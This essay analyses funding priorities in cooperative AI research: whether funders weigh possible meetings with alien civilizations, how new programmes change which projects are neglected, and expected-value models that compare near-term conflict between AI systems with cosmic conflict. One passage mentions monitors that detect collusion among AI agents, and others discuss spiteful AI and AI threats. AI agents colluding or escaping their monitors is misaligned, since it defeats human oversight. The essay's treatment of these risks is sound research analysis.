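The Foundation also supports students, including 14 new PhD fellows for 2026. It will no longer pay fellows' tuition or living costs, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* (2026). Fellows will instead get $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, $600 for wellbeing and productivity, and small equipment grants. That helps people who already have a PhD place, but it won't pay for someone to leave another career and start a PhD.

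### Who mentions aliens

Macroscopic does not mention aliens in its finance advert or its Idealist profile. The EA Forum's entry on Macroscopic does not mention them either, and describes cooperative AI as a way to reduce existential risks (those that could destroy humanity's future) from conflict.

The Cooperative AI Foundation focuses on AI systems that we can expect in the next 10 to 20 years, and wants improvements over that period or longer. In its job advert *Chief Executive Officer* (2026), it says that advanced AI could help with climate change and geopolitical conflict, but that the way AI agents interact could also cause serious harm. It gives similar reasons in *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026), where the concern is a world with millions of AI agents built by different people and companies. None of these documents mentions aliens.

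The Center on Long-Term Risk does mention alien civilizations. Its appeal for 2023 describes Cook's work on the probability that a civilization from Earth would encounter one. The work was mainly meant to inform the Center's own priorities, and the Center wrote that alien civilizations in the far future were "a consideration for our work on conflict". This is a clear public statement of the cosmic case by an organisation that works on conflict between AI systems. But it appears in a review of past research, and the Center doesn't say whether this consideration had changed any decision. The appeal's reasons for donating mention research on extraterrestrial civilizations only in a list of the Center's more general work.

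The same appeal gives much more space to another reason involving distant civilizations. The Center's researchers were studying whether we should cooperate with agents elsewhere in the universe because they may reason as we do, even though we will never meet them. If we should, the Center argued, it becomes much more important that AI systems cooperate well with agents whose values differ from theirs. In a footnote, it said it expected this argument to favour a somewhat different mix of cooperation research than concern about s-risks would. So the Center had already considered that distant civilizations might change which projects are best, though not because we might meet them.

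The Center's appeal for 2026 still mentions cooperation with distant agents but not aliens. Cook was managing director by then, so the Center must have known the argument about aliens. Perhaps it now gives the argument less weight, or perhaps donors don't need to hear it because it supports the same projects as the Center's other reasons.

### Reading the silence

The other documents may not mention aliens because meetings with them play no part in these funders' decisions. Some people at these organisations may instead give such meetings weight but not say so because it sounds odd. The documents fit either explanation, because even a funder who cared about aliens would have little reason to discuss them in a job advert for someone to manage its accounts.

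Suppose we start with a 20% chance that aliens play some part in a funder's thinking. If they do, there is a 90% chance that the funder would leave them out of such documents, and if they don't, a 99% chance. After finding no mention of them, we should put the chance that they play a part at

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.99} \approx 0.185.$$

The numbers are invented, but silence from organisations that would nearly always be silent can't tell us much.

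Embarrassment is a poor explanation, at least for the Center, which has published work on subjects as odd as threats to torment digital minds and agreements with beings we will never contact. It does keep much of its research private, but the reason it gives is that drawing attention to s-risks could be harmful. These documents contain no evidence that the private work includes an argument about aliens, or that Macroscopic or the Foundation has a hidden motive. The simplest reading is that these organizations act on the near-term reasons they give.

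Their spending is somewhat better evidence. If a funder paid for something that would be useful only if we met aliens, the cosmic case would be the obvious explanation. Cook's model comes closest, since it has little use except for thinking about other civilizations. But the Center published it as a study of what its priorities should be, and a funder might pay for such a study while still undecided. The larger sums went to projects that someone could support without thinking about aliens.

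The organisations share people as well as money. Clifton, the Center's former director, is now a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic and a trustee of the Cooperative AI Foundation. Their agreement on near-term reasons is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected funders would be. An outside funder could contribute an independent judgment of the same projects, in addition to money.

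### What the Foundation means by neglected

The Cooperative AI Foundation judges an application's neglectedness by asking whether the work is likely to happen anyway, and its tractability by asking whether the subject lends itself especially well to progress. The Foundation does not offer these questions as measurements of the whole field, and it warns that scientific progress is often hard to predict.

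Its 2026 funding call does make a claim about neglect. The partners expect market forces to solve some of the problems that arise when AI agents with different owners interact, but expect others to "fall through the gaps". For example, a company whose shopping agent keeps getting cheated has good reason to fix the agent. But if a thousand companies' agents together make a market unstable, each company may wait for the others to act.

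### The new money for agents on Earth

The 2026 fund offers a total of up to $10 million, with grants of up to $300,000 for some projects and up to $1 million for others. It covers realistic test environments, including virtual marketplaces, and research on how groups of agents fail and how to monitor them after release. It also covers tests of the systems that agents use to establish identity, reputation and commitments. The Foundation issued the call with the research charity Schmidt Sciences, the AI company Google DeepMind and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder.

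ARIA is spending far more. Its Scaling Trust programme has £49.8 million to build tools that let AI agents deal securely with others who may be dishonest.

| Source of money | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA's Scaling Trust programme | £49.8 million | Secure dealings between AI agents that don't trust each other |
| The 2026 fund | Up to $10 million | Safety of large groups of AI agents with different owners |
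| The Center on Long-Term Risk's appeal for 2026 | $400,000 | Mainly AI personas, safe intervention against s-risks and community work |

ARIA's programme is more than a hundred times as large as the Center's appeal. The two aren't directly comparable, since the Center has other income and much of ARIA's money may go to engineering, which tends to cost more than theory. Still, they show that more new money is going to work like ARIA's than to work like the Center's.

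The funder's first applicant, the team that wants to test AI agents in online markets, is now asking for money in a much less neglected area. The 2026 fund includes virtual marketplaces in its list of examples, so it might pay for this project or a very similar one. Even if it doesn't, the best ideas usually get money first, so an extra grant has to go to the next best.

To see how quickly this could matter, suppose that each doubling of spending on market tests adds the same amount of good. If total spending is *x*, the total good is then *k* ln *x* plus a constant, for some number *k*, and an extra dollar does

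$$\frac{d}{dx}(k \ln x) = \frac{k}{x}.$$

If spending triples, the next dollar does a third as much good as before. The market test in the funder's invented example would drop from 10 units of good per dollar to about 3.3. If the new money didn't affect the work on promises, that project would stay at 8 on near-term grounds alone and become the better of the two. New funding elsewhere can therefore change which cooperative AI project is best, just as the cosmic case might.

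The calculation could overstate the drop. Funding a shared test environment can make the next experiment cheaper, since the second team doesn't have to build its own. New funding can also attract researchers who later work on harder questions. But a team seeking money for another market test should explain why the 2026 fund wouldn't pay for it.

### Where bargaining research is still neglected

Some work on promises is also becoming less neglected. ARIA wants AI agents to be able to coordinate, negotiate and verify things with each other, according to its *Scaling Trust* page. Its early projects included research on using cryptography to prove that supply-chain data is genuine. The 2026 fund's interest in commitment and reputation also overlaps with the second applicant's project. If that team mainly wants to help shopping agents from different companies keep their promises, it has plenty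 of other places to apply.

Two AI systems that run civilizations would have a harder problem, because they would have no shared register of identities and no past customers to vouch for them. A better register on Earth would not change that. The new programmes may produce something useful, especially methods of verification that need no trusted third party, but their stated aims don't include this problem.

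Companies also have little reason to pay for it. A company whose agents can't trade safely loses sales now, but the risk that a far more capable system will one day make a catastrophic threat costs it nothing this year. The 2026 fund is also interested in danger from agents that aren't extremely capable individually. Schmidt Sciences says the fund was inspired in part by Google DeepMind's paper "Distributional AGI Safety", which considers how highly capable AI could emerge from networks of less capable systems.

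Doubling the funding for work on today's agents would lower the value of an extra grant for work on bargaining between much more capable ones only if the two kinds of work had the same results or researchers moved freely from one to the other. It could raise the value of that grant if the near-term programmes trained people to work on the harder problem, or lower it by drawing the few people who might work on superintelligent bargaining into better-paid work on shopping agents.

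Large funders could end this neglect quickly. Staff at Coefficient Giving write in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they expect to direct about $1 billion of their main funding partner's money to AI work in 2026. Just 0.1% of that would be $1 million, more than twice what the Center asked for. But they add that many important gaps have attracted no good applications, and that they need more staff to find people who could fill them. If the same is true of bargaining between advanced AI systems, suitable teams are scarcer than money. A funder who already has an application from a good team may then do more good than the field's low funding would suggest, while one who only sets up a new fund may wait a long time for anything worth supporting.

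### Neglected does not mean solvable

An area can also receive little money because informed people doubt that more would help. Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, wrote a testimonial for the Center's 2023 appeal. Soares said that the Center's job was worth attempting, that nobody else was even trying to do it, and that the Center had occasionally made small amounts of progress. Soares also thought it was spending effort on "obvious dead-ends". In funders' terms, the testimonial describes work that is highly neglected but of doubtful tractability.

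The Center was more positive about its own results, reporting significant progress in understanding why AI systems might fight and moderate progress in its other main programme, which included Cook's work and the research on distant agents. Its 2022 essays on when technical work on conflict makes a difference address the funder's question more directly than most, but they got little engagement. The subject may have been neglected even among readers interested in AI safety, or those readers may have found it unconvincing.

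Research on what aliens might value has received even less attention. Jim Buhler argued for such research and knew of nobody doing it at the time. Since then, Maxime Riché, who had worked in the Center's group on conflict, has given two reasons in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* why alien civilizations might produce about as much value as ours: we may know too little to expect a difference, and only a narrow range of civilizations may manage to spread through space.

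So few people are involved that a single grant could double the effort, whereas the same grant would add only a fraction of a percent to ARIA's programme. But a grant's value also depends on how much of the problem the extra research would solve. Suppose one grant would double the research on alien values and solve a millionth of that problem, while another of the same size would increase research on AI bargaining by a tenth and solve a thousandth of that one. If the two problems were equally important, the bargaining grant would do a thousand times as much good, even though its subject is less neglected.

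## How much the cosmic case adds, and to which projects

To compare the two cases, we can write each as the harm that one project would prevent on average. For the near-term case this is

$$N = p_E \times L_E \times s_E$$

where $p_E$ is the chance of a catastrophic conflict between AI systems on Earth, $L_E$ is the loss it would cause, and $s_E$ is the share of that loss the project would prevent. The cosmic case has two more factors:

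$$C = p_M \times p_C \times L_C \times d \times s_C$$

Here $p_M$ is the chance of a meeting, $p_C$ is the chance of conflict given a meeting, $L_C$ is the loss from that conflict, $d$ is the chance that the project's effect lasts until then, and $s_C$ is the share of the loss the project would prevent if that effect lasted.

A loss of 1 means losing everything of value that our civilization could otherwise achieve in the long run. Suppose the chance of catastrophe on Earth is 0.05, the loss from it is 1, and the project prevents the same share of both kinds of conflict. The shares then cancel, and we can compare the remaining factors. The three settings below are illustrations, not anyone's estimates.

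| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a meeting | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Chance of conflict, given a meeting | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Loss from that conflict | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Chance that today's effect lasts | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Product | 0.00001 | 0.0025 | 0.1485 |
| Added to the near-term value of 0.05 | 0.02% | 5% | about 300% |

In the low setting, a funder can ignore the cosmic case. In the middle setting, it would add 0.04 points to the field's score on the 80,000 Hours scale, which matters about as much as a small error in the project's budget. In the high setting, it is worth three times the near-term case and would add about 1.2 points.

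### Which input matters most

The product in the high setting is almost 15,000 times the product in the low one. The chance that today's effect lasts contributes a factor of 30 to that, compared with about 10 each for the chance of a meeting and the loss, and 5 for the chance of conflict. We can also start from the middle setting, where the cosmic case adds 5%, and change one input at a time:

| Input changed | Added at its low value | Added at its high value |
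|---|---|---|
| Chance of a meeting | 1% | 10% |
| Chance of conflict | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Loss | 1% | 10% |
| Chance that the effect lasts | 1% | 30% |

The settings probably understate how uncertain this last input is. In Tarsney's models in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, it is harder to make a predictable difference to the more distant future. As a simple version, suppose a meeting is 500 million years away, and each year there is the same small chance that something wipes out the effect of a grant. The effect has a 5% chance of lasting until the meeting if that yearly chance is about 1 in 167 million, but a chance of only about 2 in 10²² if it is 1 in 10 million.

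An effect that fades at any ordinary rate is therefore worth nothing by the time of a meeting. The 5% in the middle setting makes sense only as the chance that some trait becomes locked in almost perfectly and that the grant's effect on it lasts until then. A funder who thinks lock-in is very unlikely should use a figure far below the 0.01 in the low setting. By contrast, a discovery about aliens that only made a meeting more certain could raise the middle setting's 5% to at most 10%.

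### Why the cosmic stake is not automatically larger

A conflict on Earth, like a war between civilizations, could decide what happens to millions of galaxies. It could kill everyone, leaving no descendants to settle them, or leave power with an AI system that fills them with something worthless. That is why the loss on Earth is 1 in all three settings.

A conflict when we meet aliens might do less damage than this. By then, our descendants would have had hundreds of millions of years to use the space they held, and a war at the border might never reach most of it.

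A fair comparison of the near-term and cosmic cases counts the same people in both. Suppose the present generation accounts for a millionth of the value our civilization could ever achieve. If we counted only that millionth as the loss on Earth but the whole future in the cosmic case, the middle setting would make the cosmic case 50,000 times as large as the near-term case. Almost all of that ratio comes from including our descendants in only one of the calculations. Someone who cares only about people alive today should leave them out of both, and then a distant meeting with aliens hardly matters.

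The loss from meeting aliens could exceed 1 for someone who also cares about what happens to the aliens, or who thinks that carrying out a threat to torment digital minds would be worse than an empty universe. But AI systems on Earth could make such threats too. A suffering-focused funder would therefore have to raise the loss from conflict on Earth as well, and only the ratio between the two losses affects the result.

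The high setting is also slightly inconsistent. A catastrophe on Earth that ended our expansion would prevent any meeting, so a 5% chance of catastrophe limits the chance of a meeting to 95%. Correcting this lowers the added value only from 297% to 285%.

The assumption of equal shares is more favorable to the cosmic case. In *Comparing Alignment to other AGI interventions*, Soto (2024) sets out a model for comparing work on alignment with work on cooperation. It covers AI systems on Earth, systems from different planets, and systems that never interact physically. Each project in the model affects only one agent, usually our own AI system or civilization.

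In a meeting with aliens, our research could change only our own AI, because nobody here can retrain theirs. On Earth, several companies could adopt the same research. For example, suppose two AI systems fight if at least one of them has a certain flaw, and each independently has a 30% chance of having it. The chance of a fight is then 1 − 0.7² = 51%. Removing the flaw from only our system before a meeting would lower this to 30%, preventing about 40% of the fights. If both developers on Earth removed it, they would prevent all of the fights between their systems.

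### Comparing six kinds of project

Projects differ in how much of their value on Earth would carry over to a meeting. These are rough judgments about six kinds of work:

| Project | Value on Earth | Value at a meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring present-day agents | High | Very low |
| Bargaining theory | Moderate | Low, except for what AI systems need before they make binding commitments |
| Safe Pareto improvements | Moderate | Moderate, if early mistakes could rule them out |
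| Reducing spite | Moderate | High, if preferences become locked in |
| Research on alien values | Almost none | Unclear |
| Space governance | Low to moderate | Moderate, if early rules survive |

A monitor that detects collusion among today's AI agents will be obsolete long before any contact with aliens. It could still help people stay in control until they decide what to make permanent, but so could many other kinds of AI safety work.

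Bargaining theory lasts longer, though later AI systems could rediscover most of it, perhaps quite soon. In the agenda on safe Pareto improvements, DiGiovanni reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, but plans benchmarks and working methods so that researchers can hand open questions to AI assistants as they improve. If that works within a few years, a grant for theory now gives a head start of about that long. The head start matters for questions that people need to answer before AI systems begin to make binding commitments.

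Some of those questions concern safe Pareto improvements. DiGiovanni agrees that advanced AI systems will probably use these schemes without help, so the purpose of the work is to stop someone from ruling them out by accident. In one example, a developer forbids its AI system to change its own values without human approval, which is a sensible precaution against misalignment. But if a war between AI systems killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal to make later threats less harmful. The developer could avoid this by allowing the AI to adopt surrogate goals when it cannot consult a human.

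It may also matter whether an AI system adopts a surrogate goal before or after it fixes its demands. A system that already has the goal cares about threats against that goal, so it has reason not to provoke them by demanding too much. A system that fixes its demands first knows that any threats will target something it does not yet value, so it can risk demanding more. Others may expect this and refuse to take part.

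Researchers have not settled how to stop a surrogate-goal scheme from making an AI bolder towards rivals that stay out of it. For example, an AI might demand 60% of a disputed resource whether or not its rival joins, when it would have demanded only 50% had it known from the start that the rival would stay out. Making the same demand in both cases looks fair, but the scheme has raised the demand and made war with a rival that stays out more likely. If surrogate goals work only when they are adopted before every other bargaining commitment, a wiser successor could not repair the mistake.

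Reducing spite is even more likely to help in both cases, since one change in training could make an AI less dangerous to others on Earth and in space. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* points out that spite could also prevent well-aligned systems from forming alliances to deter misaligned ones. It lists several ways training might produce spite. For example, an AI might copy people who take revenge at their own expense, or training might favour a vengeful system because others give in to it. Developers could filter examples of such revenge out of the training data, or reward models for helping others.

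But some punishment is useful, because a system that never retaliates invites exploitation. Researchers therefore need a test that distinguishes spite from reasonable deterrence. To influence a misaligned AI, they would also have to predict which early motives a training method creates and how those motives develop into a final goal. The paper expresses doubt about whether such prediction is possible. If it isn't, the project loses much of its value, both on Earth and in an encounter with aliens.

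### Projects that depend more on aliens or space

Research on what aliens value has almost no near-term benefit. In the middle setting, it would have to prevent 20 times as large a share of cosmic conflict as a cooperative AI project worth 1 unit on Earth, just to match that project's benefit on Earth alone. The share would have to be 5,000 times as large in the low setting and about a third as large in the high setting.

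Buhler considers the subject tractable, but a reader of *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* gave a reason for caution by recommending *Xenology*, a 1970s work by Robert Freitas. Books of that period expected aliens very different from the expanding superintelligences people discuss now, and neither expectation is based on observation.

Research on alien values could be most useful for choosing between other projects. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2020 *Priority areas* places extraterrestrials under research on what to prioritize, separately from the Center's work on conflict between AI systems. Such research can be worthwhile even when it prevents nothing directly. If a study costs 1% of a funder's budget and has a 10% chance of moving the whole budget to projects that do 20% more good, it is worth 2% of the budget, or twice its cost. But a study that could not change the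 funder's choice is worth nothing by this measure.

Space governance means making rules for what states, companies and their AI systems may do in space. Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, listed it as a likely research area for 2026. According to Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), it planned to explore with Toby Ord what strategy and policy work might be useful. The appeal does not mention aliens. Rules about who may claim territory could prevent disputes between countries, which is a reason to want them even if there are no aliens.

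The cosmic benefit would come from the early standards that Sandberg recommends, which could be included in a treaty on settling space. But a treaty would need more people to keep complying than removing spite from an AI would. The treaty would have to survive changes of government, the arrival of superintelligent AI, and then expansion across many galaxies. The best time to work on including these standards is probably when governments are ready to negotiate about settling other star systems.

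### Cooperating with civilizations we never meet

Another argument supports some of the same projects even if no two civilizations ever meet. The cooperation with distant, similar reasoners that Clifton's 2020 agenda discussed is called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). Both sides can gain from it even if they want different things. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* introduced the idea by applying Hofstadter's reasoning about similar players to the whole universe.

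Suppose two distant civilizations care about different things, and each can produce either 4 units for its own values or 3 units for each side's values. If both help only themselves, each side's values get 4 units. If both cooperate, each side's values get 6 units, 3 from each civilization. If we are one of these civilizations and our choice is good evidence of the other's, we should expect cooperating to lead to more of what we value, even though our choice causes nothing to happen there.

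Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* concludes that we should plausibly care more about how our AI systems might help or harm alien civilizations, both those they meet and those whose existence they only infer. The longer text describes such work as a special kind of cooperative AI, meant to make AI systems look for outcomes that are also good for other value systems. It also argues that people on Earth who want to prevent suffering and those who want a flourishing future should do more to help each other, because doing so is evidence that similar people elsewhere will do the same.

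To estimate how much difference ECL makes, Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, compares helping our own values with helping those of a randomly chosen civilization. Let *f* be the average overlap between our values and theirs, from 0 to 1. Without ECL, a benefit to a random civilization is worth *f* times as much to us as the same benefit to our own values. Now let *a* be how strongly our choices are evidence about the choices of civilizations that share our values, and *b* the same for civilizations that don't. ECL multiplies the value of helping a random civilization by

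$$1 + \frac{b}{a} \times \frac{1-f}{f}.$$

Finnveden guesses that *f* is about 0.18 and *b*/*a* about one third, which gives a multiplier of about 2.5. Helping a random civilization by 1 unit is then worth as much as helping ourselves by about 0.45 units, instead of 0.18. Finnveden calls these numbers terrible and expects further thought to lead to a multiplier between 1.5 and 10.

Critics dispute the value of *b* in this formula. If our choices are evidence only about agents who already share our values, *b* is zero, the multiplier is 1, and ECL changes nothing. Buhler (2023) argues for something close to this in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*. When two agents' decisions match, the reason is probably a shared origin, such as similar genes or experiences, which also tends to produce similar values. For example, your choice after lunch is more likely to match your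 own choice from before lunch than that of a stranger in another galaxy who accepts the same theory. Buhler adds that human reasoning depends so much on mood and circumstance that we could hardly predict the values of any agents whose decisions do match ours. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, also thinks it plausible that agents' decisions are much more correlated with those of agents who share their values.

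We can partly answer one part of Buhler's objection. We may not need to know exactly what distant civilizations want, because most of them would probably prefer cooperative neighbours to spiteful ones. But this doesn't help if we can't infer anything about their choices from ours. If *b*/*a* is one hundredth and the overlap in values stays the same, the multiplier falls to about 1.05.

A high multiplier also adds little when the starting value is small. Finnveden deliberately leaves aside how valuable it is, before considering ECL, to make AI systems treat other civilizations better. If the cosmic case adds 0.02%, multiplying all of it by 10 gives only 0.2%. In the middle setting, the same multiplier would raise 5% to 50%. Multiplying the whole amount overstates the effect, because ECL increases the value of benefits to the aliens, while much of the loss in our settings is our own.

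In an extension of the model, Soto notes that choosing one project is evidence that similar civilizations also choose it, and therefore do less of the alternatives. A decision to fund cooperation instead of alignment might mean that there are more cooperative AI systems elsewhere but fewer aligned ones.

### Acausal safety

Acausal safety is research on how AI systems should handle interactions with agents they can reason about but not affect physically. *Acausal safety*, a funding appeal on Manifund, a site for charitable projects, describes plans by Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Chi Nguyen to keep AI systems from drifting into causal decision theory without careful thought. An agent that follows this theory judges a choice only by what that choice causes. In Hofstadter's game, it would keep the 5 dollars, even against players who reason exactly as it does.

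The three researchers argue that this problem can't be left for a superintelligence to solve. An AI that follows causal decision theory will want its successors to follow much the same theory, and greater intelligence need not change that. Developers could also train an AI to reason this way without noticing, since most multi-agent reinforcement learning rewards it. The researchers believe that in a world with aligned AI, handling such interactions badly could lose all of humanity's resources, while handling them well could multiply the value humanity creates. They give no probability for either outcome.

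Thomas Larsen, who helped fund the project, worried that the subject was so difficult that the team might make no progress, and that any progress might be harmful. He still thought it was good for some people to work on it, and he trusted this team to be careful.

In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), Andrew Critch argues that reasoning about distant civilizations should not dominate work on AI safety, and that it mostly adds some weight to ordinary values such as honesty, nonviolence and respect for other people's boundaries. One reader doubted that we could know what distant civilizations agree on. Most of them might, for example, dislike logarithmic spirals and forbid them.

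These ideas favour some of the same work as the possibility of meeting aliens does. The Manifund appeal lists safe Pareto improvements as a possible later focus, and the Center on Long-Term Risk supports them both for acausal safety and for reducing the harm from AI conflict in general. Finnveden names spite and hasty commitments as problems to target. Bargaining theory may also help, since *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats ECL as a bargaining problem in which the parties are unsure of each other's values and circumstances.

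Research on promises between AI strangers gains less from the cosmic case. According to *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a post about common objections, ECL usually doesn't require checking whether the other agent has cooperated, and the idea of racing to make commitments doesn't fit it well. Better verification could therefore help a lot where two civilizations meet but do almost nothing for cooperation with agents we never meet, whereas a less spiteful AI would help in both situations.

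### When the cosmic case changes the order

Let *k* be the amount that the cosmic case adds in a given setting, so that *k* is 0.05 in the middle one. Let *r* be how much of a project's effectiveness on Earth carries over to a meeting, with *r* = 1 for a project that prevents equal shares of both kinds of conflict. Its total value is then

$$N(1 + kr).$$

Two projects with about the same *r*, such as two studies of spite, therefore stay in the same order.

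The funder's market test does 10 units of good on near-term grounds and the work on promises does 8. Suppose *r* is 0.1 for the market test and 1 for the work on promises. The work on promises then does more good overall when 8(1 + *k*) is greater than 10(1 + 0.1*k*), which happens when *k* is above 2/7, or about 29%. In the middle setting, the market test does more good, by 10.05 to 8.4. In the high setting, the work on promises does more, by about 32 to 13. ECL could raise the middle setting's 5% above the threshold only if its multiplier were near the top of Finnveden's range and applied to most of the cosmic value.

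The cosmic case could change the choice more easily if the gap were smaller. If the promises did 9.8 units on near-term grounds, they would move ahead once the cosmic case added about 2.3%, so even the middle setting would be enough. If new funding for market tests had already put the promises ahead, the cosmic case would only confirm the choice.

Doubts about whether a project does good or harm can outweigh all of this. If better promises were as likely to help extortion between civilizations as to help trade, *r* would be close to zero for the work on promises, and the market test would rank above it even at the high setting. Spite reduction and efforts to keep safe Pareto improvements available seem less exposed to this problem, so they would be the first to rise in a funder's ranking as the cosmic case grew stronger. Research on alien values would compete with them only near the high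 setting, or when a funder had a specific decision that depended on its results.

The comparison with vaccines depends less on aliens than the high setting suggests. A funder who counts the whole long-term future as a possible loss from AI conflict must also count it as a possible loss from a pandemic. If we went extinct, other civilizations might settle some of the space we would have reached, but *Implications of ECL* estimates that about a third of the space we could reach before any aliens would stay empty without us. Even someone who cared as much about the aliens' values as about our own would still have a strong reason to prevent extinction. To choose between vaccines and cooperative AI, the funder should first compare how likely a pandemic and an AI conflict are to end civilization, and how much a grant would reduce each risk.
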